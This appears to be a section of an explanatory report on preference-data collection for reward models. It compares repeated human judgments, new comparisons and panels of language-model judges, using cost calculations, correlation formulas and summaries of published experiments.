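A comparison needs a prompt and two responses, which may cost only a few cents if the prompts come from existing conversations and language models write the responses. Human judgments usually cost more. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite a price of $0.67 per preference judgment from Google Cloud's annotation service, compared with the $0.0011 they paid per label from GPT-4o. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair and its annotation time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair.

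The table shows what $3,000 buys if a judgment costs $0.65.

| Cost of producing a comparison | k | Comparisons | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1 | 4,285 | 4,285 |
| $0.05 | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| $0.05 | 5 | 909 | 4,545 |
| $2.00 | 1 | 1,132 | 1,132 |
| $2.00 | 3 | 759 | 2,277 |
| $2.00 | 5 | 571 | 2,855 |

When comparisons are cheap, moving from one judgment per comparison to three yields 65% fewer comparisons and 5% more judgments. At $2 per comparison, it yields 33% fewer comparisons and twice as many judgments. A comparison might cost $2 if an expert writes the prompt, or if a crowdworker has to hold a conversation first, as Anthropic's did.

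### How much a repeated judgment is worth

A reward model usually learns more from a new comparison than from another judgment of an old one, because the new comparison adds a new prompt and new responses as well as another opinion. Repeated judgments also often correct the same error. If a model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer response A, and 90% of people prefer it, the first few judgments will probably all move the prediction in the same direction.

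The size of this overlap determines how many new comparisons a set of repeats is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' departures from the model's prediction on the same comparison. By a standard formula for clustered samples, k judgments on one comparison are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judgments on separate comparisons.

The Brier score gives an estimate of ρ. Rater disagreement sets a minimum score, which was 0.137 in the earlier calculation for InstructGPT. Any excess over this minimum comes from the model misjudging how people split, which affects all raters alike. ρ is therefore the excess divided by the total score. A model with a Brier score of 0.19 would have ρ = (0.19 − 0.137) / 0.19, or about 0.28, and three judgments on one comparison would be worth 1.9 judgments on separate comparisons.

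Under these assumptions, the $3,000 budget with cheap comparisons buys the equivalent of 4,285 separate judgments at k = 1 and about 2,900 at k = 3. With $2 comparisons, k = 3 buys more than k = 1, about 1,460 compared with 1,132. At that price, k = 5 would buy about 1,350, less than k = 3.

In general, k judgments are better value than one when

c / j > kρ / (1 − ρ).

With three judgments per comparison and ρ = 0.28, repeats break even when a comparison costs 1.2 times as much as a judgment, or about $0.76. Repeats become more attractive as ρ falls, which happens when raters are noisier or when the model already predicts the split well. They also become more attractive when new comparisons are hard to find or closely resemble those already in the dataset.

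This calculation probably overstates the value of repeated judgments. It measures how precisely a model can learn from the kinds of comparison it has seen, and leaves out the benefit of new comparisons that cover unfamiliar topics. It also assumes that developers keep all the votes instead of reducing them to a majority label.

### A test with labels from Gemini

*Judging with Confidence* contains the most direct published comparison of the two strategies for preference judgments. The researchers trained two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as judges that state the probability that people would prefer one response to another. One training set had 50,000 comparisons with one judgment each, and the other had 5,000 with ten judgments each. The prompts and responses came from JudgeLM, a collection with responses from 11 open models.

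For each judgment, the researchers gave Gemini-2.5-Flash one of seven personas at random, such as a safety advocate, someone who prefers short answers, or an everyday user. The everyday user had four times the weight of each other persona. The test set had 1,000 further comparisons with ten Gemini judgments each.

The judges with ten labels per comparison learned through supervised fine-tuning, imitating a target text that contained the vote share and, in one version, a written explanation. The judges with single labels learned through reinforcement learning, with the Brier or log reward described earlier.

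In the table, squared error measures the distance between the judge's probability and the share of the ten votes, and agreement measures how often the judge matches the majority label. The rescaled models were not fine-tuned. The researchers only divided the models' raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data.

| Model | Training | Squared error | Agreement | F1 | Calibration error | Brier score |
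|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Rescaled only | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.567 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma | 5,000 × 10, fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.562 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Gemma | 5,000 × 10, with explanations | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.558 | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| Gemma | 50,000 × 1, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.590 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Gemma | 50,000 × 1, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.578 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
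| Qwen | Rescaled only | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.498 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen | 5,000 × 10, fine-tuning | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.559 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Qwen | 5,000 × 10, with explanations | 0.103 | 81.2% | 0.608 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| Qwen | 50,000 × 1, Brier reward | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.580 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Qwen | 50,000 × 1, log reward | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.558 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

With the Brier reward, the single-label judges beat both kinds of ten-label judge on every measure except the F1 score for Qwen. The researchers conclude that, for a fixed annotation budget, many comparisons with one label each, used with reinforcement learning, are more efficient than fewer comparisons with ten labels each. They attribute this to the greater variety of prompts.

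The log-reward results fit this explanation less well. Those judges had the same 50,000 labels, but for Qwen they did slightly worse on all five measures than plain fine-tuning on ten labels. For Gemma, changing the reward from Brier to log raised the squared error by 0.017, while moving from the Brier-reward judge to plain fine-tuning on ten labels raised it by 0.021. The choice of reward therefore mattered almost as much as all the differences between the two strategies. The researchers suggest that the log reward makes training less stable because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

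Supervised fine-tuning may also have made poor use of the ten-label data. On Gemma, both ten-label judges matched the vote shares less closely than the rescaled model, which had learned nothing from those labels. This may be because imitating a target text gives no credit for a nearly correct number. If the target is 0.7, writing 0.8 is as wrong as writing 0.1, whereas the Brier reward favors the closer answer. The amount of training differed too. Fine-tuning made three passes over its data, while reinforcement learning made one pass but generated 32 answers to each prompt.

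An experiment in the appendix addresses part of this problem. The researchers trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 comparisons, using the vote shares from the ten labels. It did better than the original model but still worse than the judges trained on 50,000 single labels, so the training method can't explain the whole difference. The experiment covered only one model, though, and if the researchers again made one pass through the data, that model had only a tenth as many training steps as those judges.

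Using Gemini as the labeler probably favored single labels. Ten judgments from the same model, even with different personas, are likely to overlap more than judgments from ten people, which raises ρ in the formula above and reduces the value of each repeat. Ten is also far more than the three to five judgments in most datasets that collect repeats, so the later ones would have added little.

The advantage of single labels was smaller on PandaLM, where three people judged each of 1,000 comparisons. The Brier-reward judges agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen, compared with 72.5% and 71.9% for the ten-label judges with explanations. These gaps are smaller than the standard error of each figure, about 1.4 points. The ten-label judges had higher F1 scores, which give equal weight to A, B and ties, at 0.627 against 0.622 for Gemma and 0.642 against 0.556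 for Qwen.

The two training sets had the same number of judgments but would cost different amounts with human raters. At $0.65 per judgment and $0.05 per comparison, the single-label set would cost $35,000 and the ten-label set $32,750. At $2 per comparison, they would cost $132,500 and $42,500. The experiment therefore approximates an equal-budget test only when comparisons are cheap.

### Evidence from human raters

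No published study appears to have compared these two options for reward models on an equal budget using human preference judgments. The most useful substitute comes from the MultiPref experiments in *ResponseRank*, which varied the number of training comparisons and included one method that used all four judgments for each comparison.

*ResponseRank* was designed to learn more from a single judgment. It sorts comparisons by how strong the preference seems, then trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score differences. One sign of strength is response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is clear. The method ranks comparisons only against others by the same annotator with texts of similar length, because some people read faster than others and long texts take longer. If this works, developers could estimate preference strength without paying for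 extra judgments.

With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard Bradley-Terry model to match its performance. With the response times recorded in MultiPref, it scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, below the standard model's 52.6% and about the same as a version with random strength rankings (47.7%). MultiPref's annotators also answered detailed questions and justified their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision itself. Using the annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear gave 53.2%, too small a gain over the standard model to distinguish from chance.

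Agreement among all four annotators was a better signal, raising the score to 55.6%. The researchers report that this version needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard model, but it used four judgments on each, so it needed 2.8 times as many judgments. Repeated judgments would therefore save money only if producing a comparison cost more than six times as much as judging it once, or $3.90 at $0.65 per judgment. That break-even price is much higher than the formula suggests. One reason may be that *ResponseRank* used the extra judgments only to rank the strength of preferences, and still took the preferred response from one randomly chosen judgment.

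The same results allow a rough comparison at an equal number of judgments. Collecting four judgments on each of a quarter of the comparisons takes as many judgments as collecting one on every comparison. The paper gives results for 20% and 30% of the training set, on either side of 25%. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Judgments per comparison | Share of comparisons | Passes through the data | RewardBench 2 | MultiPref majority labels |
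|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 52.6% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 51.1% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 3 | 37.7% | 71.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 40.8% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 3 | 37.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 3 | 41.2% | 75.0% |

On RewardBench 2, whose prompts and responses come from outside MultiPref, spreading the judgments over more comparisons was better by more than 11 points. At the smaller sizes, four judgments per comparison did no better than one, so the model seems to have needed more varied training data rather than more accurate labels.

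On MultiPref's own test comparisons, repeated judgments beat the best single-label result by at most about 1 point. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of comparisons. With two passes, the standard model scored 73.5% with a fifth of the data and 74.2% with all of it. When more comparisons of the same kind stop helping, spending the budget on extra judgments instead sacrifices little accuracy.

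This comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers didn't design it as a test of budgets, and the models trained on four judgments per comparison used a different training loss. That loss seems to reduce overfitting by itself, since even random strength rankings raised accuracy on MultiPref from 70.9% to 72.2%. The test labels were majority votes, which favor a model that learns about agreement. The full training set had only about 5,800 comparisons after the researchers removed ties.

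*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots for social conversation, tests more directly what extra human judgments add when the comparisons stay the same. Three people judged each pair of responses. Reward models trained on one random judgment per pair matched unanimous test labels 71.0% and 72.5% of the time, depending on their design. Those trained on all three judgments scored 70.6% and 72.1%. If two extra judgments per comparison add nothing, spending that money on new comparisons is unlikely to do worse. But the experiment measured only accuracy, and people judged how engaging the responses were. The researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

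Research in neighboring fields also tends to favor spreading labels across more items. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt found that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones if the budget is large enough. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the number of labels fixed while training search models, marking one relevant passage for every query, two for half the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. Search results got worse as the labels were concentrated on fewer queries. However, the extra labels came from a language model and identified different passages instead of repeating a judgment.

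### What scores across datasets can show

Wang and colleagues trained the Llama 3 70B base model separately on four datasets and tested each version on RewardBench. The versions trained on data with several annotators per item had the highest overall scores.

| Training data | Annotators per item | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 or 5 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
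| OpenAssistant | Several | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 1 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 1 | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 produced the best model with about a fifteenth as many comparisons as HH-RLHF, which shows that a small dataset can beat a much larger one. This result doesn't show that the extra annotators were responsible, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

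HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are the closest pair, since the same company built both and annotators rated the same five qualities, but their contents have little in common. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks such as summarizing a document, and they averaged about 2,500 characters. HelpSteer2's prompts averaged about 700 characters, and more than 95% of them came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The team spread these prompts over roughly 1,000 topics and favored the most complex prompts.

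The responses changed as well. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote all of HelpSteer's responses, while HelpSteer2's came from several generations of NVIDIA models, a Mistral model, and human writers, and were three times as long on average. The annotation process also changed, as described earlier, including clearer guidelines and heavy filtering.

The scores by category suggest that the content of the training data mattered a great deal. On Chat, the HelpSteer model did at least as well as the HelpSteer2 model, although its data had only one annotator per response. It fell behind on Safety and Reasoning, where it was barely better than guessing. A dataset of business documents is unlikely to teach a reward model when a dangerous request should be refused. If noisy labels were the HelpSteer model's main problem, it should have struggled with Chat too, unless the Chat items are easy enough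 to hide the noise.

The training procedure may also have helped HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and used the same settings for the other datasets. They trained for two passes over HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 but only one over OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF. They partly credit training on five separate ratings, which, unlike HH-RLHF's binary choices, can teach a model to distinguish a long response from a good one.

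The order does not hold on older preference test sets, which Wang and colleagues reported separately. On those, the HH-RLHF model scored 68.8%, HelpSteer 67.7%, OpenAssistant 66.7% and HelpSteer2 66.5%. A dataset may therefore lead on one benchmark because its contents and labels closely resemble that benchmark.

### Dataset size and label noise

If new comparisons help mainly by adding variety, simply collecting more of them may not help. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

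Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose with the amount of training data, but larger models gained less. SafeRLHF had the highest average gains, at 2.4% to 4.7% each time the data doubled. Shen and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 1.1%, from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries.

These rates give a rough estimate of the accuracy a developer loses by collecting three judgments per comparison instead of one. In the example with $0.05 comparisons, k = 1 buys 1.5 more doublings of data than k = 3, which would add about 1.7 points of accuracy at the lower rate and 3.6 to 7.1 points at SafeRLHF's. With $2 comparisons, the difference is 0.6 doublings, which would add about 0.6 points at the lower rate and 1.4 to 2.7 points at SafeRLHF's. Repeated judgments would have to add at least this much accuracy to justify their cost, but experiments that hold the comparisons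 fixed have found no consistent gain from them with human data.

On RewardBench, more data often didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* likewise found that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. A developer who collects single judgments to afford more comparisons therefore benefits only if the added comparisons cover something useful.

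Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors by randomly reversing some of the labels. They report that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, but in their detailed results, models trained with 30% of labels reversed kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

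Models can tolerate random errors because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones. If 75% of labels on similar comparisons favor A, reversing 30% of them at random leaves 60% in favor of A. The best prediction is still A, but the model needs more examples to learn this.

If errors are independent, taking the majority of three judgments would reduce an error rate of 30% to 21.6% and raise the margin of correct labels over wrong ones from 40 to 57 percentage points. The number of examples needed to detect a weak pattern falls with the square of this margin, so each majority label is worth about two single labels but requires three judgments. Majority labels become better value when producing a comparison costs about as much as judging it, which is close to the break-even point calculated earlier.

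When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the reward models' calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The models had been overconfident, and the reversed labels pushed their predictions toward 50%. Dividing the scores by a constant would have a similar effect without damaging any labels. A lower calibration error is therefore weak evidence that one set of labels is better than another, unless the models trained on them distinguish clear comparisons from close ones equally well.

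Random reversals are a poor model of mistakes that raters share, such as overlooking the same false claim. Collecting more comparisons or adding raters from the same pool would not correct these mistakes.

### When the goal is to predict disagreement

The case for repeated judgments is stronger when the model must recognize which items people disagree on. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied this with 3,113 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. The annotators decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on the votes of 3 to 100 annotators per item and compared them with models trained on majority labels.

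Accuracy was 77.8% with all the votes and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement rose much more, from 0.487 with majority labels to 0.643 with all the votes. Label smoothing, which treats clear and contested items alike, never raised this correlation above 0.489.

Ten annotators per item were enough for 87% to 95% of the improvement in matching the overall split of votes, but identifying the items that people disagreed about required 20 to 50. Few preference datasets have close to that many. Three to five judgments per comparison may improve predicted probabilities without reliably showing which comparisons are contested.

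Kohli kept the items fixed and changed only the number of votes, so these results don't test a fixed budget. Collecting 20 judgments on each of the roughly 2,200 training items takes about 44,000 judgments, enough to cover 44,000 items once. A model trained on this wider range of items might learn which kinds divide people, even with only one judgment per item. Developers would still need repeated judgments on a test set to check whether it had.

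Developers can also spend more on each comparison without collecting a second judgment. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers training examples in which the preferred response is the best of several candidates. It recommends using more candidates when human labels are scarce and fewer when labels are cheap, because collecting additional examples is then more efficient.

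The paper notes that choosing the best candidate is easier than ranking them all, and says this takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons for N candidates. But log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons in total. Finding the best of four responses this way therefore takes three judgments, as many as asking three people about one pair. A single rater who sees all four responses at once may need much less time, especially when the candidates are images.

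## Several language-model judges in place of repeat human raters

A judgment from a language model costs a tiny fraction of a human one, so a developer who can't afford three people per comparison might ask several models instead. There are three ways to collect repeated machine judgments:

- Resampling asks one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers.
- Prompt variation asks one model under different instructions, criteria or personas, as in the equal-budget test labeled by Gemini.
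- A jury asks different models.

Resampling one model averages out only the randomness in its answers. Varying the prompt also reduces the influence of any particular wording, and using a jury of different models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. None of these methods removes a mistake that all the judges make.

### Why shared errors limit a panel

The formula for the value of repeated human judgments also applies to k equally accurate machine judges. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging this many independent judges:

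effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Six judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent judges. This number approaches 1/0.6 as more judges with the same correlation are added, so even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent judges.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in a judge's error is common to all models, 25% is specific to the model, 15% comes from the wording of the prompt and 10% is random. Judgments resampled from the same model with the same prompt share all but the random part, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

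| Method | Correlation of errors | Six judgments are worth | Limit with unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Prompt variation | 0.75 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Jury | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

Correlation between judges also reduces the benefit of a majority vote. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If they all give the same verdict on 60% of comparisons and judge independently on the rest, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.6 and the majority is right only 86% of the time.

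Some shared errors also favor the same kind of response in every comparison. If every judge favors longer responses, the reward model will learn to favor them too, however many judges or comparisons the developer adds. Random errors are less harmful because a reward model can average them out across similar comparisons. Extra language-model judges therefore mostly remove errors that the reward model could have averaged out anyway.

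### How often models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 ten-option questions that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, averaging roughly 60%, and on one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

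Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection between them. Errors were more correlated between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Choosing the most accurate models for a jury may therefore make their errors less independent.

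These figures can't be used as ρ for preference judging. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on wrong answers depends on the number of options and on how tempting each wrong option is. With only two options, judges who are both wrong always agree, so the useful figure is how often they are wrong on the same comparisons. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons, both will be wrong on 4% if their errors are independent and on 13.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

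### Agreement among models and among people

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating preference data in many languages and compares human and model judgments. Three PhD students and six models, including GPT-4, judged the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The table averages the published agreement rates for each kind of pair of judges.

| Who is compared | Average agreement | Range |
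|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78.4% | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| A model and a person | 82.9% | 74.3% to 90.3% |
| Two models | 92.7% | 89.6% to 96.0% |

The high agreement between models does not show that their labels are more accurate. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of two-way choices if their errors are independent and on 100% if their errors are identical.

The procedure also made the models more likely to agree. Each model scored both responses for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then again with the order reversed, and the team averaged the scores. The students only chose a response or declared a tie. Part of the gap may come from the models' shared criteria and the extra averaging.

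The models agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge usually picks the more popular response. But they matched one student 87% of the time on average and another only 78%, so they were better substitutes for some people than for others.

These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ for preference judging. Count a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as −1, and define a judge's error as the difference between its verdict and the average verdict in the population. If ties are rare, the average product of two verdicts is twice their agreement rate minus 1. This gives 0.57 for two people, 0.66 for a model and a person, and 0.85 for two models. If the students are a random sample of the population, then

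- one model's average squared error is 1 − 2 × 0.66 + 0.57 = 0.25;
- the average product of two models' errors is 0.85 − 2 × 0.66 + 0.57 = 0.10;
- the correlation of their errors is 0.10 / 0.25, or about 0.4.

At this correlation, six models are worth about two independent ones.

The same calculation gives one person an average squared error of 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. By this measure, one model's judgment predicted the population's split better than one person's, and the average of six models was about as accurate as the average of three people. Averaging an unlimited number of similar models would match only about four people. These estimates are rough because they rest on 300 comparisons and three computer science students, who are a poor sample of the public.

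Language models' vote shares are also a poor substitute for human ones because the models agree with each other too often. If opinion split in the same proportion on every comparison, the human raters' 78.4% agreement would correspond to a split of about 88 to 12, and the language models' 92.7% to about 96 to 4. A reward model trained on the language models' vote shares would therefore be overconfident about human preferences, even if the language models always picked the more popular response.

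Jin and colleagues had at least five models judge every pair but used only GPT-4's labels for the final dataset. They left combining the models' labels to future work.

### Juries and single judges

In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) tested every jury of two to six models from a pool of six, 57 juries in all, and measured each jury's kappa with human labels on three datasets. The table shows the best jury for each dataset alongside two single judges and a debate between three copies of GPT-4o. The copies played a psychologist, a critic and a member of the public, and discussed the responses before voting.

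| Judges | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.389 | 0.586 | 0.354 |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-27B | 0.396 | 0.673 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| Debate between three GPT-4o personas | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |

A different jury performed best on each dataset. On PandaLM, GPT-4o alone did better than all 57 juries. The best juries beat the best single judge's kappa by 0.039 on FairEval and 0.019 on MT-Bench, but these gains are probably exaggerated because the researchers picked the winners from 57 candidates using the same data. FairEval has only 80 comparisons, so each kappa on it has a standard error of nearly 0.1.

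Larger juries were not better, and no jury of five or six models ranked in the top three on any dataset. If members have equal votes, weaker judges can outvote a stronger one, and this lowers accuracy most when the weaker judges make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two weak judges that always agree would decide every verdict of a three-member jury, so the jury would be no more accurate than either of them.

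FairEval also shows that the judges in a jury can share a bias. It compares responses from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o agreed with people on 92% of the comparisons where they preferred Vicuna, but on only 59% of those where they preferred GPT-3.5. The other OpenAI model and both Llama models also favored Vicuna, while the two Gemma models showed almost no such bias. The three best juries on this dataset all included Gemma-2-27B, which suggests that adding a judge with different errors helped more than adding one with the same errors.

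The debate raised GPT-4o's kappa on FairEval but lowered it slightly on the two larger datasets. Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o alone to label their preference data because it was more consistent across datasets and needed less computing power. The responses came from Llama and Gemma models, so this choice also avoided having a model judge its own output.

### Learning how to combine judges

A developer can also learn how much weight to give each judge. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges, each told to score one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. They trained small models to predict an overall preference score from the ten scores. The table shows the share of the variation in preference scores that each method explained.

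| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Average of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Simple linear adjustment | 54.4% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

This gain is much larger than the juries' gain, but each judge here measured a different quality rather than repeating the same judgment. Adding judges therefore supplied missing information as well as reducing error. The baseline was the best of these specialized judges. A single judge that considered all ten qualities together would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done much better than 35.3%.

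The preference scores also came from a language model, which played 14 personas ranging from a child to a professor. If the judges and the personas share a bias, the bias counts as accuracy in this test. The results therefore support learning the weights, but they don't measure how well the method would predict human preferences.

Learned weights helped when the judges used their scales differently. When the team made some judges systematically harsh or generous, the simple average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. A developer with some human judgments could fit such a combination to them, but it still couldn't correct a mistake that all the judges make on the same responses.

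### When simple scoring worked better

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested resampling by its effect on the language model that developers ultimately want to improve. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team turned the scores into preference pairs for direct preference optimization. They compared three ways of obtaining a score:

- Take the model's single most likely answer.
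- Sample five answers at random and average them.
- Average all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

The language model trained on the single most likely answer scored 1.9 points higher across several benchmarks than the one trained on averages of five samples, and 1.4 points higher than the one trained on weighted averages. He and colleagues suggest that random sampling adds noise. Averaging may also have given different scores to responses that would have tied with whole-number scores, producing more pairs with no real difference in quality.

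More elaborate instructions did not help either. Scoring each response separately with a short prompt led to an average benchmark score of 43.5. Scoring two responses together lowered this to 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations lowered it further to 40.3. The model scored 34.0 before preference training.

Other studies found problems with scoring responses separately. Arif and colleagues found that GPT-4o's kappa with human labels was 0.249 when it scored responses separately and 0.382 when it scored them together on the same ten-point scale. Jin and colleagues found that separate scoring often gave similar responses identical scores. The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. A method that matches human choices less closely could still produce useful training pairs if it mainly captures large differences in quality. Several benchmarks in *AIR* also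 use language models as judges, so a gain on them may partly reflect the preferences of other models.

### Machine votes that correct human labels

Some developers keep one human label per comparison and use machine votes to decide how far to trust it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten score differences between the preferred and rejected responses. In about 25% of comparisons, the response that the human rater had rejected scored higher on average.

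They checked this measure against labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation comparisons where the reward models most strongly supported that label. It agreed on 54.4% where the score difference was near zero, and on 16.4% where the models most strongly opposed the human label. Reward models trained only on the 20% of comparisons with the most doubtful labels did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing those labels made the same comparisons useful for training.

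Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe the doubtful labels as incorrect, but many could be minority preferences. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. By the earlier calculation, that rate is consistent with each rater picking the more popular response about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of labels would favor the less popular response even if no rater made a mistake. Reversing those labels moves the dataset toward majority labels, which tend to make a reward model overconfident about what individuals prefer.

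The choice of test labels affected the result here too. Ordinary training reached higher accuracy on the original human labels than training with reversed or softened labels. The team attributes this to overfitting to noise and prefers the corrected models because they were more stable across three validation sets, two of which relied on GPT-4's labels. The corrected models also made policy training steadier. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses to harmful prompts clearly better, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

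Using the ten reward models is more like resampling the same data than consulting ten independent judges. Changing the order of the training data can reveal labels that don't fit the general pattern, but all ten models will learn any mistake that raters make often enough to become part of that pattern.

### Machine votes that estimate disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used resampling to estimate how far people would disagree about a comparison with one human label. They sampled ten verdicts from Llama-3-70B and calculated a margin from the a verdicts in favor of the first response:

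m = |a − 5| / 5.

The margin is 1 if all ten verdicts agree, 0.6 if they split eight to two and 0 if they split evenly. It enters the Bradley-Terry loss as follows:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m),

where σ is the logistic function. The model needs a score difference one point larger to reach the same loss when m is 1 as when m is 0. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart on comparisons where the sampled verdicts agree.

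Because the formula takes an absolute value, it ignores which response the language-model judges preferred. If all ten verdicts contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, and training pushes the reward model harder toward the human's choice. The voting method in *Secrets of RLHF* would treat such labels as probable errors. If the verdicts split evenly, the margin is 0 and the ordinary loss applies, so the human label keeps its usual weight.

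Three annotators each estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 test comparisons. On the 106 comparisons with more than one valid answer, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' average estimate from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it hardly changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The gain was larger on comparisons from datasets not used in training, where it rose from 0.377 to 0.488.

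These samples are small, and a correlation of about 0.6 on 106 comparisons has a standard error of roughly 0.06. Padmakumar and colleagues trained the new model and tuned its learning rate, but the baseline was an existing public model, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the synthetic votes. A version trained with random margins would have helped separate the two effects, especially since *ResponseRank* improved accuracy on one test even with random rankings of preference strength.

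### Human labels that guide an ensemble

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human verification with both resampling and a jury. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and sorted them in two stages. In the first, fewer than 20 trained annotators verified labels over about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they would have completed roughly 80,000 to 120,000.

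Language models first described each comparison, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good response needed. Annotators then made the final decision using these descriptions and detailed instructions. They had to check facts by searching the web and test code by having a language model run it. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the method was not designed to record how people's opinions differ.

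The developers then used the human labels to guide a group of language-model judges, which initially had nine members:

1. They trained a reward model and found the human-labeled comparisons that it got wrong or was unsure about.
2. They searched the unverified data for similar comparisons.
3. They showed the judges up to eight related examples with human labels.
4. Each judge answered several times, and the developers combined its answers into one verdict before combining the verdicts of different judges.

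They repeated this process eight times. In the second stage, reward models and language-model judges sorted the millions of remaining pairs without further human work.

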